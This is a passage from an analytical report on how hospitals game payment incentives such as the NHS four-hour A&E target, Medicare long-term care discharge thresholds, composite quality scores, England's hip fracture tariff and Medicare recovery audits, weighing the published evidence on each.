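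Gruber and colleagues had much better data, covering 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. There was a very large spike in departures just before the four-hour deadline. Patients really were leaving then, and false times explain little of the spike. If staff had invented times, some final digits would probably have appeared too often, and a test of those digits suggested that less than 1 percent of records were wrong.

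The target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 percent, but did not significantly increase procedures or days in the hospital. Gruber and colleagues infer that many of the extra admissions were placeholders, made to meet the target. These admissions helped raise the government's inpatient payments by about 5 percent. They were gaming by the definition used here, even though the patients had moved to a ward and every recorded time was accurate.

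Yet among patients affected by the target, time in the department fell by 21 minutes and deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent. Gruber and colleagues reported the same 21 minutes and 14 percent in the version they published in 2023. Two of the three researchers worked at the Institute for Fiscal Studies. Its *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that deaths within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 percent of affected patients, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

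The whole country adopted the target at once, and no systematic data exist from before it, so the team had to estimate what would have happened without it. They fitted a smooth curve to patients who left before three hours or after six hours and forty minutes, and used it to fill in the range between. The difference between the curve and the actual departures shows how many patients left earlier because of the target. The team then compared deaths among patients who left shortly before four hours with the number they would expect from that mix of patients.

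This method works only if the patients whom doctors hurried were similar to those who still waited too long. If doctors had hurried healthier patients, deaths among those who left before the deadline would look low even if hurrying had no benefit. The two groups were similar in age and in how many arrived by ambulance, and the hurried patients had slightly more existing illness, which would make the estimated benefit too small. The method also assumes that hospitals did not take staff away from patients who would have left within three hours. The team looked for signs of this and found none.

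Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses to find out why fewer patients died. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, regardless of how much admissions rose. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount. Both results suggest that shorter waits, rather than the placeholder admissions, saved lives.

The target probably saved lives, but the estimate of 15,000 a year may be too high. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* summarizes a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which linked delays of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients. That is a rise in mortality of 1.2 percentage points among patients who were sick enough to need a bed and waited at least two hours past the target. A fall of 0.4 points from an average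 saving of 21 minutes is a much larger effect per minute, even though that group includes many patients who went home.

The four-hour target is still in force in 2026. NHS England planned to abolish it a few years ago, and Black (2022) opposed the plan in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*. The formal standard remains 95 percent, but hospitals have been far below it for years. NHS England has set lower interim goals of 78 percent for March 2026 and 82 percent for March 2027. Since September 2025 it has published league tables that rank hospital trusts partly on four-hour performance, so a poor result again brings public embarrassment.

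A lower goal can let a hospital meet its target while neglecting the patients it admits. In the data Gruber and colleagues used, hospitals admitted 24 percent of emergency patients. A hospital aiming for 78 percent within four hours could leave nearly all of those patients waiting longer, provided it dealt with everyone else in time. In a newspaper opinion piece, *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, Galloway alleges that hospitals game the figures and put the sickest patients at risk. Such gaming is possible under a 78 percent goal, but an opinion piece cannot establish how common it is.

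### Long-term care hospitals and the day payment jumped

American long-term care hospitals treat patients who need hospital care for weeks, often on a ventilator. Since 2002, Medicare has paid them a fixed amount per stay, with a lower amount for short stays. The cutoff is five-sixths of the average stay for the patient's diagnosis, so a hospital knows in advance the day on which the payment for each patient will rise. In an example from Medical Xpress (2015), the standard payment for a patient on prolonged ventilation was $79,128 if the patient left on day 29 or later, but could be as low as $31,376 on day 28.

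*Strategic Patient Discharge* (Eliason, Grieco and colleagues, 2018) found that these hospitals disproportionately discharged patients just after the payment jumped. The pattern was stronger at for-profit hospitals, hospitals that large chains had bought, and those located inside or beside another hospital. An appendix by Eliason and colleagues reports that 68.1 percent of patients between 2004 and 2013 left on or after what the team calls the "magic day." That percentage is weak evidence by itself, since many patients would have stayed that long anyway. The timing of the jump provides stronger evidence, because it varied by diagnosis and changed from year to year, according to a summary of the same research by McDevitt, Eliason and colleagues. Patients' illnesses would not follow those changes, so discharges that follow them must be a response to payment.

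The timing of discharges may not have harmed patients much. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney studied the same jump, averaging about $13,500 by their estimate, and also found that discharges rose substantially after it. The additional patients discharged were relatively healthy, and the team found no compelling evidence of an effect on deaths. This suggests hospitals were keeping patients who could have left earlier, at Medicare's expense.

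Medicare changed its payment formula for short stays in long-term care hospitals in October 2017. The hospitals' trade association reported that the change was meant to remove the financial incentive to delay discharge (AHA, 2017). MedPAC's *Long-term care hospital services* (2018) explains that Medicare now pays a blend of what an ordinary hospital would receive and 120 percent of the long-term hospital's daily rate. The daily rate gets more weight as the stay lengthens, until the payment reaches the full amount.

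Paying 120 percent of the daily rate removes the jump to the full payment at the dividing line. If the full payment is $36,000 and the average stay is 30 days, the daily rate is $1,200 and the dividing line is day 25. At 120 percent, the hospital receives $1,440 a day, which adds up to exactly $36,000 over 25 days.

But a payment that rises gradually can still reward hospitals for delaying discharge. Suppose also that an ordinary hospital would receive $12,000 for this patient and that the weight on the daily rate rises evenly to 100 percent on day 25. The payment is about $33,660 for a 24-day stay and $36,000 for a 25-day stay, so the last day brings in about $2,340, while the costs in Eliason's appendix average roughly $1,300 a day. On these figures, the hospital no longer gains a large sum by keeping a patient past one particular night, but each extra day from about day 16 to day 25 still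 brings in more than it costs. Extra days before or after that period lose money.

MedPAC judged that the new formula greatly reduced the jump in payment, but that judgment is about the incentive, not how hospitals responded to it. *Strategic Patient Discharge* gives good reason to expect that discharges became less concentrated, because they had tracked payment so closely before. It gives much less reason to expect shorter stays. The threshold itself remains, as MedPAC's *Long-term care hospitals payment system* (2024) shows.

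### Rankings and the worst quarter

Medicare cuts payments by 1 percent for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on hospital-acquired conditions, a penalty CMS left unchanged for 2027. This penalty is also all or nothing, but hospitals don't know in advance what score they need to avoid it. They can estimate the cutoff from past years, but they can't stop exactly there as an ambulance service could stop at 75 percent. The yearly turnover among penalized hospitals adds to the uncertainty.

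This uncertainty about rank makes altering any single record less valuable, as in the worked example, but it also weakens the reward for real improvement. A hospital that prevents three infections may still fall in the ranking if its neighbors prevent four.

Under a ranking, one hospital's gaming can also cause another to be penalized. Suppose an honest hospital has the 30th-worst score out of 100, five places clear of the penalty. If ten lower-ranked hospitals start attributing doubtful infections to other causes and overtake it, it becomes the 20th worst and loses 1 percent of its payments, although its patients are no worse off. With a fixed cutoff, its penalty would not depend on what the others reported. The honest hospital now has a reason to classify doubtful cases the same way. If every hospital does so to the same degree, the ranking returns to its original order and Medicare collects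 as much as before, but every hospital's infection figures are wrong.

That is a prediction based on the payment rule. The infection-reporting studies in the previous section cannot test it because they do not separate the effect of ranking from the effects of the infection definitions and of who applies them.

The evidence on public rankings is better, but it mostly concerns whether hospitals respond at all. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers published a report on the quality of 24 hospitals, gave other hospitals their results privately, and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve. They did not lose or gain patients because of the report, and managers of the poor performers said they acted to protect their hospitals' reputations.

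New York has published death rates after heart surgery since 1989. The reports put pressure on hospitals that the state named as unusually bad, while those in the middle largely ignored the data. Deaths fell dramatically, but another study cited by Bevan and Hamblin found that such compulsory reports give surgeons a reason to turn away the most difficult patients. Those patients do not appear in the surgeon's record, and turning them away does not make results bunch at a threshold.

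### Whether sliding scales reduce gaming

Value-based purchasing comes closest to a pure sliding scale, because Medicare returns the 2 percent it withholds in proportion to each hospital's total score. If the average score were 40 out of 100, each point would be worth 0.05 percent of base payments, or $50,000 to a hospital that receives $100 million. Every point is worth the same amount to a given hospital, so researchers would not expect results to cluster at a particular score, even if hospitals had altered their records extensively.

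Small payments can also limit gaming, whatever the shape of the scale. Medicare runs a similar program for nursing facilities, and *Size of the Financial Incentives in Medicare's Skilled Nursing Facility Value-Based Purchasing* reports that the median adjustment in its first three years was a loss of $10,336. Few facilities would risk much for that amount. In 28 percent of cases the facility received the maximum penalty, which a worse score could not increase, so even a sliding scale can have a range of scores where the incentive disappears.

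The readmissions penalty rises gradually from zero once a hospital passes the threshold, rather than jumping. Ziedan and Kaestner's results suggest that hospitals barely responded to that threshold, either by improving care or by gaming the measure. If so, the penalty's gradual start cannot be credited with preventing gaming.

Smooth payment probably reduces gaming in which hospitals time a decision to cross a payment threshold. A long-term care hospital has less reason to keep a patient one more night when that night brings in $2,340 instead of $13,500 or more. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong, because discharges shifted whenever the day on which they became profitable changed.

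When providers alter records or record selectively, the evidence suggests that paying on a sliding scale mainly makes the gaming harder to see. Medicare pays private plans a little more for each additional qualifying diagnosis, with no threshold, and the plans still coded more heavily than traditional Medicare. Because there was no spike in the data, Geruso and Layton had to infer the heavier coding from average scores in whole counties. England's ambulance inspectors could detect altered response times from the times alone, because the services had a reason to change those just over eight minutes. A designer who replaces a cutoff with a sliding scale loses that cheap check and needs to budget for another way to find false records.

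## Combining several measures into one score

Most hospital schemes track several results but pay on one number. Medicare averages six scores to rank hospitals on hospital-acquired conditions. England's hip fracture tariff pays a supplement only if a patient's care meets every criterion on a list. How the designer combines the measures determines whether a hospital can make up for neglecting one by doing well on another.

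### Why pay for more than one thing

The standard economic argument comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the personal cost of that effort depends only on the total. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. In a simple version with two tasks, where each hour raises the matching result by one unit, the worker chooses hours t₁ and t₂ to maximize

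fixed sum + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two rates and C is the cost of effort. An hour costs the worker the same on either task, so every hour goes to the task with the higher rate. If preventing infections earns $100 an hour and relieving pain earns nothing, pain relief gets no time. Raising its rate to $60 changes nothing, because infections still pay better. Real staff also have professional standards, and the first hours on a neglected task usually achieve the most, so the shift is less extreme. But it does happen. When England rated ambulance services on their most urgent calls, the worst response rate for less urgent calls fell.

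This argument for paying equally for both tasks can also support paying for neither. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding one task becomes less worthwhile as the competing tasks become harder to measure, and that a fixed wage can be best even when one result is easy to measure. Their main example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They also cite a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. A composite measure would not have stopped her, and it protects only the tasks that can be measured well enough to include.

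Averaging also reduces noise. In the model, noisy measures make pay depend partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. If six scores are equally noisy and their errors are independent, their average has about 41 percent as much random variation as a single score.

### Averages, minimums and bundles

Suppose a hospital scores 0.5 on both infection control and pain relief. It then moves staff from pain relief to infection control, which raises its infection control score to 0.8 and lowers its pain relief score to 0.4. The hospital earns more if payment depends on its average score, which rises to 0.6, but less if payment depends on its lowest score, which falls to 0.4.

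Paying on the minimum can reward a hospital even when its other measures get worse. A hospital that goes from 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.55 and 0.6 has raised its minimum, although its stronger measure has fallen by a third. The minimum is also more affected by chance, since one unlucky result can determine the whole score.

Neither averaging the scores nor using the lowest one helps if the same trick raises both measures. If Medicare adjusts both scores using the same recorded diagnoses, a hospital that codes its patients as sicker might raise each score from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises both the average and the minimum. Ten measures that depend on one record can therefore be easier to game than two that depend on separate records.

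In *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization*, Kabra, Karzand and colleagues (2024) analyze whether a combined score can meet two goals. The stricter goal is that no underlying measure gets worse whenever the score improves or stays the same. The weaker goal is that a hospital with the best score it can achieve is Pareto-optimal, meaning it cannot improve one measure without worsening another.

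Any average with positive weights achieves the weaker goal. If a hospital could improve one measure without worsening the others, doing so would raise its average, so that average could not already have been the highest possible. But a single score generally cannot achieve the stricter goal, as the move to 0.8 and 0.4 shows. An exception is when two measures always rise and fall together, so either can stand for both. When measures can vary independently, the designer has to keep a separate score for each.

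These proofs cover only scores built by selecting measures or adding them with weights, not minimums or bundles. They also assume the measures can vary continuously, and Kabra and colleagues leave noisy and incomplete data to future work. For gaming, the most important assumption is that the measures are accurate. If a hospital raises every measure by changing its records, the score has met the stricter goal even though no patient is better off.

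An all-or-nothing bundle like the hip fracture tariff applies to each patient separately, so good pain relief for one cannot offset poor pain relief for another. *Incentivizing Hospital Quality Through Care Bundling* (Grašič, Villaseñor and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of rule matters, using hip fracture figures for 2014–15.

| Way of combining eight criteria | England | Wales |
|---|---|---|
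| Average share of patients meeting each criterion | 94% | 65% |
| Share meeting the worst criterion | 77% | 22% |
| Share meeting all eight | 67% | 1% |

The same care makes Welsh hospitals look mediocre on the average score but very poor on the bundle score. Unlike Wales, England had been paying hospitals for achieving the bundle since 2010.

Grašič and colleagues also use a simple model to compare a bundle with separate payments. Suppose a hospital can earn £100 for each of two extra steps in a patient's care, or £200 only if it does both. If the steps cost £60 and £120, separate payments lead it to do only the first, while the bundle leads it to do both, because the total cost of £180 is less than the £200 payment. If the second step costs £160, the hospital still does the first step under separate payments, but does neither under the bundle. A bundle leads hospitals that are close to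 meeting the whole standard to do more, but can lead those missing one expensive step to do less.

A bundle also creates a cutoff for each patient. If the tariff's £1,335 supplement were divided equally among the nine criteria, each would be worth about £148. Under the bundle, once the hospital has met eight criteria, meeting the ninth earns it the full £1,335. This gives the hospital a strong incentive to complete the patient's care, but an equally strong one to record care it didn't provide.

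### The hip fracture tariff

The nine criteria follow existing standards from the British Orthopaedic Association and the British Geriatrics Society. They include surgery within 36 hours, shared care by a surgeon and a geriatrician (a specialist in the care of older people), rehabilitation led by a geriatrician, an assessment of bone health, and steps to prevent another fall. In April 2012, the NHS added memory tests before and after the operation. Hospital staff enter the results in the National Hip Fracture Database, a registry that clinicians set up in 2007 to compare the quality of care.

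When the tariff began in April 2010, the government cut the basic price for every hip fracture patient and offered a £445 supplement for each one who received the full bundle. It raised the supplement to £890 the next year and £1,335 the year after, which was about 20 percent of the basic price. Most hospital schemes have put 5 percent or less at stake.

Wales is a useful comparison because its hospitals follow the same clinical guidelines and use the same registry, which also publishes their results. Welsh hospitals receive a budget based on local population, with no supplement for good hip fracture care. Grašič and colleagues compared 271,173 English patients with 15,092 Welsh ones from 2008 to 2015. They estimate that the tariff raised the share of patients who received the full bundle by an average of 52.5 percentage points over five years. The effect was 26.6 points in the first year,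 46.7 in the second and 60.6 after that. It grew as the supplement grew, but hospitals also had more time to hire staff and reorganize, so the study cannot show how much of the growth came from the larger supplement.

| Criterion | Estimated effect of the tariff, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Shared care by surgeon and geriatrician | +56.2 |
| Geriatrician's assessment around the time of surgery | +42.8 |
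| Jointly agreed care protocol | +24.0 |
| Bone health assessment | +23.3 |
| Rehabilitation led by a geriatrician | +17.2 |
| Surgery within 36 hours | +13.1 |
| Falls prevention | +4.5 (not significant) |
| Memory test before surgery | +0.3 (not significant) |

Some of the largest effects may reflect better recording. The registry left a field blank when a hospital had not met a criterion, and Grašič and colleagues counted every blank as a failure. A hospital that gave the care but did not fill in the form would have appeared to fail. The supplement gave English hospitals, but not Welsh ones, a reason to complete the form. In England, recorded rehabilitation led by a geriatrician rose from 8 to 88 percent of patients in the tariff's first year. In Wales it rose from 20 to 76 percent in the same year without any payment, which looks more like a change in recording than a change in care.

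Changes in recording are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. The number of geriatricians working in English hospitals rose substantially after the tariff began, and hospitals would not have needed to hire them just to change what they recorded. The time of surgery is also harder to falsify, because operating theaters keep their own records of it. The share of patients who had surgery within 36 hours rose from 57 to 77 percent in England and from 60 to 64 percent in Wales. But Wales never had more than 13 hospitals in the registry, so a few unusual ones could affect the comparison.

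The 36-hour limit has remained the hardest criterion for English hospitals to meet. *Achieving hip fracture surgery within 36 hours* cites a registry report in which hospitals met it for 71.4 percent of patients and lost £15.9 million in supplements on the rest. Once an operation is late, the hospital has no financial reason to meet the other criteria, so bundling the criteria could worsen care for those patients.

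Grašič and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it. After missing a criterion before or during surgery, hospitals in both countries were about 14 percentage points less likely to meet all the later ones. The drop was 1.5 points smaller in England, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If money had been driving the later care, the drop should have been larger in England. One possible reason is that the staff who arrange rehabilitation don't know the patient has already missed the time limit for surgery. Where designers can't rely on staff not knowing, Grašič and colleagues suggest paying separately for an early step that depends heavily on chance and matters less to patients.

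The study did not test whether surgery times bunched just before 36 hours, as ambulance times did at eight minutes. This would be an easy check on the criterion tied to the most money.

### Whether more patients survived

The tariff does not pay for survival, so death rates can help show whether it improved care or only paperwork. *Pay for performance and hip fracture outcomes* (Metcalfe and colleagues, 2019) compared England with Scotland, which had no such tariff. According to Grašič and colleagues, the study found that deaths within 30 days fell by 1.7 percentage points more in England than in Scotland between 2010 and 2016. Better paperwork alone should not have produced this difference.

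The comparison with Scotland cannot fully separate the effect of the payment from the effects of collecting and publishing the data, because Scotland was outside the English and Welsh registry. The registry began three years before the tariff, and Neuburger and colleagues (2015) linked its launch to better care and survival. The comparison with Wales avoids this problem because England and Wales shared the registry, but it covers care but not deaths.

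In *A comparison of methods for health policy evaluation with controlled pre‐post designs*, O'Neill, Kreif and colleagues (2020) compared 62 English hospital trusts that reported receiving tariff payments with 49 that reported none, over the three years before the tariff and the year after it. The result depended on the statistical method.

| Method | Change in deaths within 30 days, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
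|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −0.80 | Yes |
| Synthetic control | −0.51 | No |
| Interactive fixed effects | −1.23 | Yes |
| Generalized synthetic control | −0.62 | No |

O'Neill and colleagues distrusted the difference-in-differences estimate because deaths in the two groups were already following different trends before the tariff. They preferred the last method, which uses patterns among the unpaid trusts to predict what would have happened at each paid trust without the tariff. It performed best in simulations where they knew the true effect. By this method, the share of patients who had surgery within 48 hours rose by 5.9 percentage points, but the confidence interval for deaths ran from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 0.4. They concluded that nobody could be confident the tariff worked.

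That is a fair reading of the first year, but it is weak evidence against the tariff as a whole. All four estimates are in the direction of fewer deaths. The supplement that year was a third of its later size, and only 34 percent of English patients received the full bundle. Some of the unpaid trusts may also have been trying to meet the standard, which would hide part of the effect.

The United States is a much looser comparison. In *Learning from England's Best Practice Tariff*, Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues found no improvement in American hip fracture outcomes between 2000 and 2016, while England's death rate fell below the American one. They estimate that the United States could save more than 38,000 lives a year. Attributing a gap that large to a payment rule would require ruling out every other difference between the two health systems.

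The tariff very probably changed care and probably saved some lives. That makes it the strongest candidate among these schemes for a composite score that resisted gaming. However, no one has published a check of the registry entries against patients' notes, so it isn't known how many of the ticked boxes were true.

### Premier and Advancing Quality

From 2003 to 2009, Medicare ran a voluntary trial with Premier, an alliance of American hospitals. For each of five conditions, Medicare combined measures of recommended care into one score, based mainly on how often patients received the care they were eligible for. A hospital could offset a poor result on one measure with a good result on another. In the trial's early years, the best-scoring tenth of hospitals for each condition earned a 2 percent bonus on their payments for that condition, and the next tenth earned 1 percent.

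*The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha et al., 2012) compared deaths at 252 Premier hospitals with those at more than 3,000 others. Over six years, deaths within 30 days fell about equally in both groups. Hospitals may have improved only the recorded care, or the recommended care may have had too little effect on survival to produce a detectable difference.

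In October 2008, all 24 hospital trusts in the North West of England joined Advancing Quality, a scheme modeled on Premier's. *Reduced Mortality with Hospital Pay for Performance in England* (Sutton et al., 2012) compared deaths from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia with deaths from other conditions and with deaths in the rest of England. In the first 18 months, the death rate for the three conditions fell by 1.3 percentage points more than expected, or about 890 fewer deaths.

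The survival gain did not last. *Long-Term Effect of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England* (Kristensen et al., 2014) followed the same hospitals for 42 months. Their scores kept rising, but deaths from the three conditions then fell faster in the rest of England, and by the end the difference was only 0.1 points and no longer significant. This is a poor result by the first section's test of resistance, because scores went on improving after the hospitals' survival advantage had disappeared. It doesn't prove gaming, though, because the other hospitals may have caught up. Better habits may also have spread to patients whose care earned no bonus, since deaths from conditions outside the scheme fell faster in the North West.

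Premier and Advancing Quality combined similar measures in similar ways, but only Advancing Quality, the English scheme, showed even a temporary fall in deaths. The difference must come from something other than the composite score, or from chance. Advancing Quality offered larger bonuses (up to 4 percent in its first year), covered every hospital in its region, and regularly brought staff together to share what they had learned.

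### Medicare's averaged scores

The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program lets good results on one measure offset bad results on another. CMS weighted the measures differently until recently, when, according to Serpa and colleagues, it switched to an equal average of whatever scores a hospital has. Some small hospitals treat too few patients to receive all six scores, so each score they have counts for more.

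For example, a hospital might score 1.2 on line infections, where higher is worse, and exactly average (0) on everything else. Its average would be 0.2 if it had six scores but 0.6 if it had only two. In 2020 the worst quarter of hospitals began at about 0.33, so this hospital would lose 1 percent of its payments only if it had two scores. With two scores, each point it took off its line infection score would also lower its average three times as much as with six, whether it prevented infections or attributed them to another source.

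Small hospitals' share of those penalized rose from 21.8 percent in 2015 to 28.1 percent in 2020. The new average may have contributed to the increase, but CMS also limited the influence of extreme scores and revised the safety composite in the same period. Earlier studies cited by Serpa and colleagues found that the program was only marginally associated with fewer hospital-acquired conditions, and that its scores agreed poorly with patient satisfaction surveys. Those findings raise doubts about whether the score measures safety well, but they do not show whether averaging made it easier to game.

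Value-based purchasing also combines many measures, but it spreads less money over them. For example, if a hospital has $2 million at stake across 20 equally weighted measures, each is worth $100,000, which may not cover the cost of improving it. In practice, the value of an improvement varies by measure and by hospital. *Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton and colleagues, 2018) found some evidence that hospitals improved most on the measures where improvement would earn them the most, as the multitask argument predicts. Combining measures into one score therefore does not by itself spread effort evenly. The excess-days measure avoids the need to choose weights for different kinds of return to the hospital by counting them all in days.

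### The bundle, the money or the clinicians

| Scheme | How it combined measures | Money at stake | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture tariff | All criteria, for each patient | Up to 20% of the basic price | Probably fell |
| Premier | Average across recommended care | Bonus of 1–2% at first | No effect found |
| Advancing Quality | Average across recommended care | Bonus of 2–4% in the first year | Fell at first, but the effect faded |

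The tariff differs from the other two schemes in how it bundles measures, the size of its payment, its use of an existing registry and its focus on a single injury. Doctors' professional bodies had written its criteria, so managers who wanted the money and clinicians who wanted better care were asking for the same things. No study of these schemes separates the effect of combining measures from the effects of the data source, the payment and the clinicians' support.

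Grašič and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of bundling, because they compare England with Wales, which had the same registry and clinical standards. Their comparison still measures the combined effect of a large payment and a bundle. They credit the bundle with raising performance on all the criteria to similarly high levels in England, while performance in Wales continued to vary widely between criteria. That fits their model, but large separate payments could also have raised the weakest criteria most, since those had the most room to improve. England did pay separately for each part of good stroke care, but comparing those results with the hip fracture results would also reflect differences between the two conditions.

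A direct test would randomly assign hospitals to earn either £1,335 for meeting all nine criteria or about £148 for each one met. Both groups would use the same registry and have the same outside checks of patients' notes. Comparing their false entries would show whether more hospitals falsely record the last criterion as met when the full £1,335 depends on it.

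## Audits and how many records to check

An outside auditor can check patients' notes to see whether a hospital gave the care it recorded. Each check takes a trained reader's time, so payers check only a small share of records. That share can be smaller if the hospital loses more when an auditor finds a false record.

### When an audit deters

Suppose a false record raises a hospital's payment by g, and an auditor checks the record with probability p. If the auditor finds it, the hospital repays g and also pays a fine of F. The hospital's average profit from the false record is then

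g − p(g + F)

Cheating stops paying once p(g + F) is at least g. Solving for the fine gives

F ≥ g × (1 − p) ÷ p

For a false record worth $5,000, a little less than the major complication in the first section's example, the fine would have to be:

| Share of records checked | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|
| 4% | $120,000 |
| 10% | $45,000 |
| 25% | $15,000 |
| 50% | $5,000 |
| 100% | $0 |

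Medicare's auditors checked about 4 percent of hospital admissions at their busiest. Without a fine, a hospital that cared only about money would stop cheating only if auditors checked every record, because getting caught would just mean returning money it was never owed. The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every false record they read. If they miss half, the chance of catching a false record (p) falls from 4 to 2 percent, and the fine has to rise to $245,000. It takes less than this to deter most hospitals, since staff generally don't want to falsify records and managers fear prosecution and bad publicity.

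Taking back the whole payment, instead of only the excess, works like a fine, and its effect depends on how profitable the cheating was. If upcoding raises a payment from $5,000 to $10,000, losing all $10,000 amounts to a $5,000 fine, which deters upcoding only if auditors check at least half of all records. But if a hospital receives $7,000 for admitting a patient who could have gone home and spends $6,800 on the care, it gains $200 and risks losing $7,000, so checking 3 percent of such stays is enough. A low audit rate can therefore deter admissions that are barely profitable, but it has little effect on very profitable upcoding.

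### Medicare's recovery audits

*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023) studies the largest of Medicare's audit programs. In 2011 Medicare began letting four private firms, each with its own region, take back payments for hospital stays that patients had not needed. A firm's software flags suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then reads the patient's records. Of these reviews in 2011, 37 percent found an overpayment, 6 percent an underpayment and 57 percent no error. The firm earns 9 to 12.5 percent of the amount it corrects. The hospital usually loses the whole payment for an unnecessary stay but pays no fine, although the firm can refer suspected fraud to the authorities.

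Payments reclaimed through audits rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. At the peak, the average hospital lost about $1 million a year, or 3 percent of its Medicare inpatient revenue. That is four times the average readmissions penalty that Shi cites.

The firms concentrated on hospitals that seemed to make the most errors, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border between two firms' regions. One hospital in Oklahoma had 1.44 percent of its admissions audited in 2011, while its neighbors across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42 percent. Shi also predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state, so that the estimate would reflect the firm's aggressiveness rather than how suspicious the hospital looked.

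For each additional percentage point of admissions that a firm audited in 2011, hospitals admitted 1.9 percent fewer Medicare patients by 2012. That is about two fewer admissions for each extra one audited, though hospitals may have been responding partly to audits in later years. Stays of two days or less fell by 4.6 percent, while longer stays changed little. Over the five years to 2015, total admissions fell by an average of 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore stronger for short stays, which policymakers had singled out, than for admissions overall.

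Shi calculates in two ways how much Medicare had saved per hospital by 2015 for each extra point of auditing. The two calculations differ in how much of the reclaimed money they count as later returned to hospitals to settle their appeals.

| | Medicare returned 68% | Medicare kept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Admissions deterred | about $1.85 million | about $1.85 million |
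| Total savings | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Fees to the audit firms | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Savings per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |

The government's evaluation counted only recovered money, so it missed most of the benefit. Shi estimates national savings of $9.28 billion from 2011 to 2015, but this assumes that hospitals everywhere responded like those near the borders.

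The formula helps explain how a 4 percent audit rate with no fines could have such an effect. Many short stays were probably borderline admissions, so a small expected loss could change the decision. The firms also targeted short stays, so p was higher for them than for the average admission. And some hospitals may not have realized how many of their admissions were unnecessary. Shi notes that admissions fell over two years, whereas crackdowns on Medicare fraud have cut spending almost at once. Heavily audited hospitals were also more likely to install software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules as doctors decide whether to admit. Much of the effect therefore looks more like hospitals correcting poor decisions they previously had no reason to examine than like hospitals giving up deliberate gaming.

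Hospitals that faced more audits recorded fewer diagnoses per admission, even though the patients they still admitted were presumably sicker. Shi takes this as a sign that the audits also reduced upcoding.

### Whether the audits harmed patients

The savings would not have been worthwhile if hospitals had turned away people who needed a bed. To check whether they had, Shi used a 2013 Medicare rule that barred the audit firms from questioning the need for any stay that crossed two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. on Monday and leaves on Wednesday morning has crossed two midnights. One who arrives at 1 a.m. on Tuesday and also leaves on Wednesday morning has crossed only one, so an auditor can still reject the stay. The two patients are otherwise likely to be similar.

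Shi compared Medicare patients who arrived at Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after. Once the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the later arrivals. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Among patients of moderate severity, admissions fell by 5 percentage points, or about a quarter, and returns did not rise.

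This is good evidence that the audits did little harm to these patients, but most of them probably still spent the night in the same hospital under a different billing status. The share whom hospitals kept under observation rose by the same 0.7 points, and the share sent home directly did not change. We can therefore learn little from this result about what happens when an audit leads a hospital to send a patient home. The Florida data also do not include deaths. A separate analysis of Medicare claims found no increase in deaths among emergency patients, but Shi calls it only suggestive because those claims do not identify emergency visits reliably.

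The fall in admissions near the regional borders included planned admissions, but the Florida comparison leaves them out. Shi argues that emergency patients tend to be sicker, so any harm should have appeared among them first. That is plausible, but it wasn't measured.

### What the audits cost hospitals

For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance. Their administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011 for each extra percentage point in the audit rate and returned to normal after about a year, which suggests that hospitals mainly paid for software, consultants and training. Medicare saved $24–29 per dollar of audit firms' fees, or about $4–5 per dollar when hospitals' compliance costs are included. That return is still high, but it leaves out what Medicare spent on hearing appeals.

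Hospitals disputed many of the denials. In August 2014 Medicare offered to return part of the reclaimed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals, though it had already paid the firms their fees on those claims. The settlement shows a weakness in paying auditors by results, although it does not show how many denials were wrong. A firm that earns about 10 percent of each denied payment has a reason to reject doubtful claims, because it loses little if the hospital later wins. The money recovered is also a performance measure, and an auditor can raise it by denying claims unfairly. Fining the firm for each denial overturned on appeal would reduce this incentive.

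Another drawback of the audits, which were meant to protect a different payment rule, is that they contributed to the growth of observation. This affected patients' bills and made the readmission count less accurate. The Florida comparison is stronger evidence of the auditors' contribution than the national trends, because readmission penalties applied equally to patients who arrived before and after midnight.

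### Electronic records and upcoding

The audits Shi studied mostly concerned whether a patient should have been in the hospital. *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* (Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, 2022) examined whether the same program limited upcoding. The paper looked at electronic order entry, software that fills in patients' charts from templates and lets doctors copy text from earlier charts, including those of other patients. After adopting it, hospitals reported more complex patients, which raised Medicare's payments by an estimated $1 billion a year.

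Medicare tried recovery audits in six states from 2005 to 2009 before expanding them nationwide in 2010, so the team could compare hospitals subject to audits with hospitals not yet subject to them. The audits weakened the link between the software and reported complexity, especially where auditors had learned to recognize templates and copied text. Medicare began the pilot in the states where it paid the most, so the comparison is not a clean experiment.

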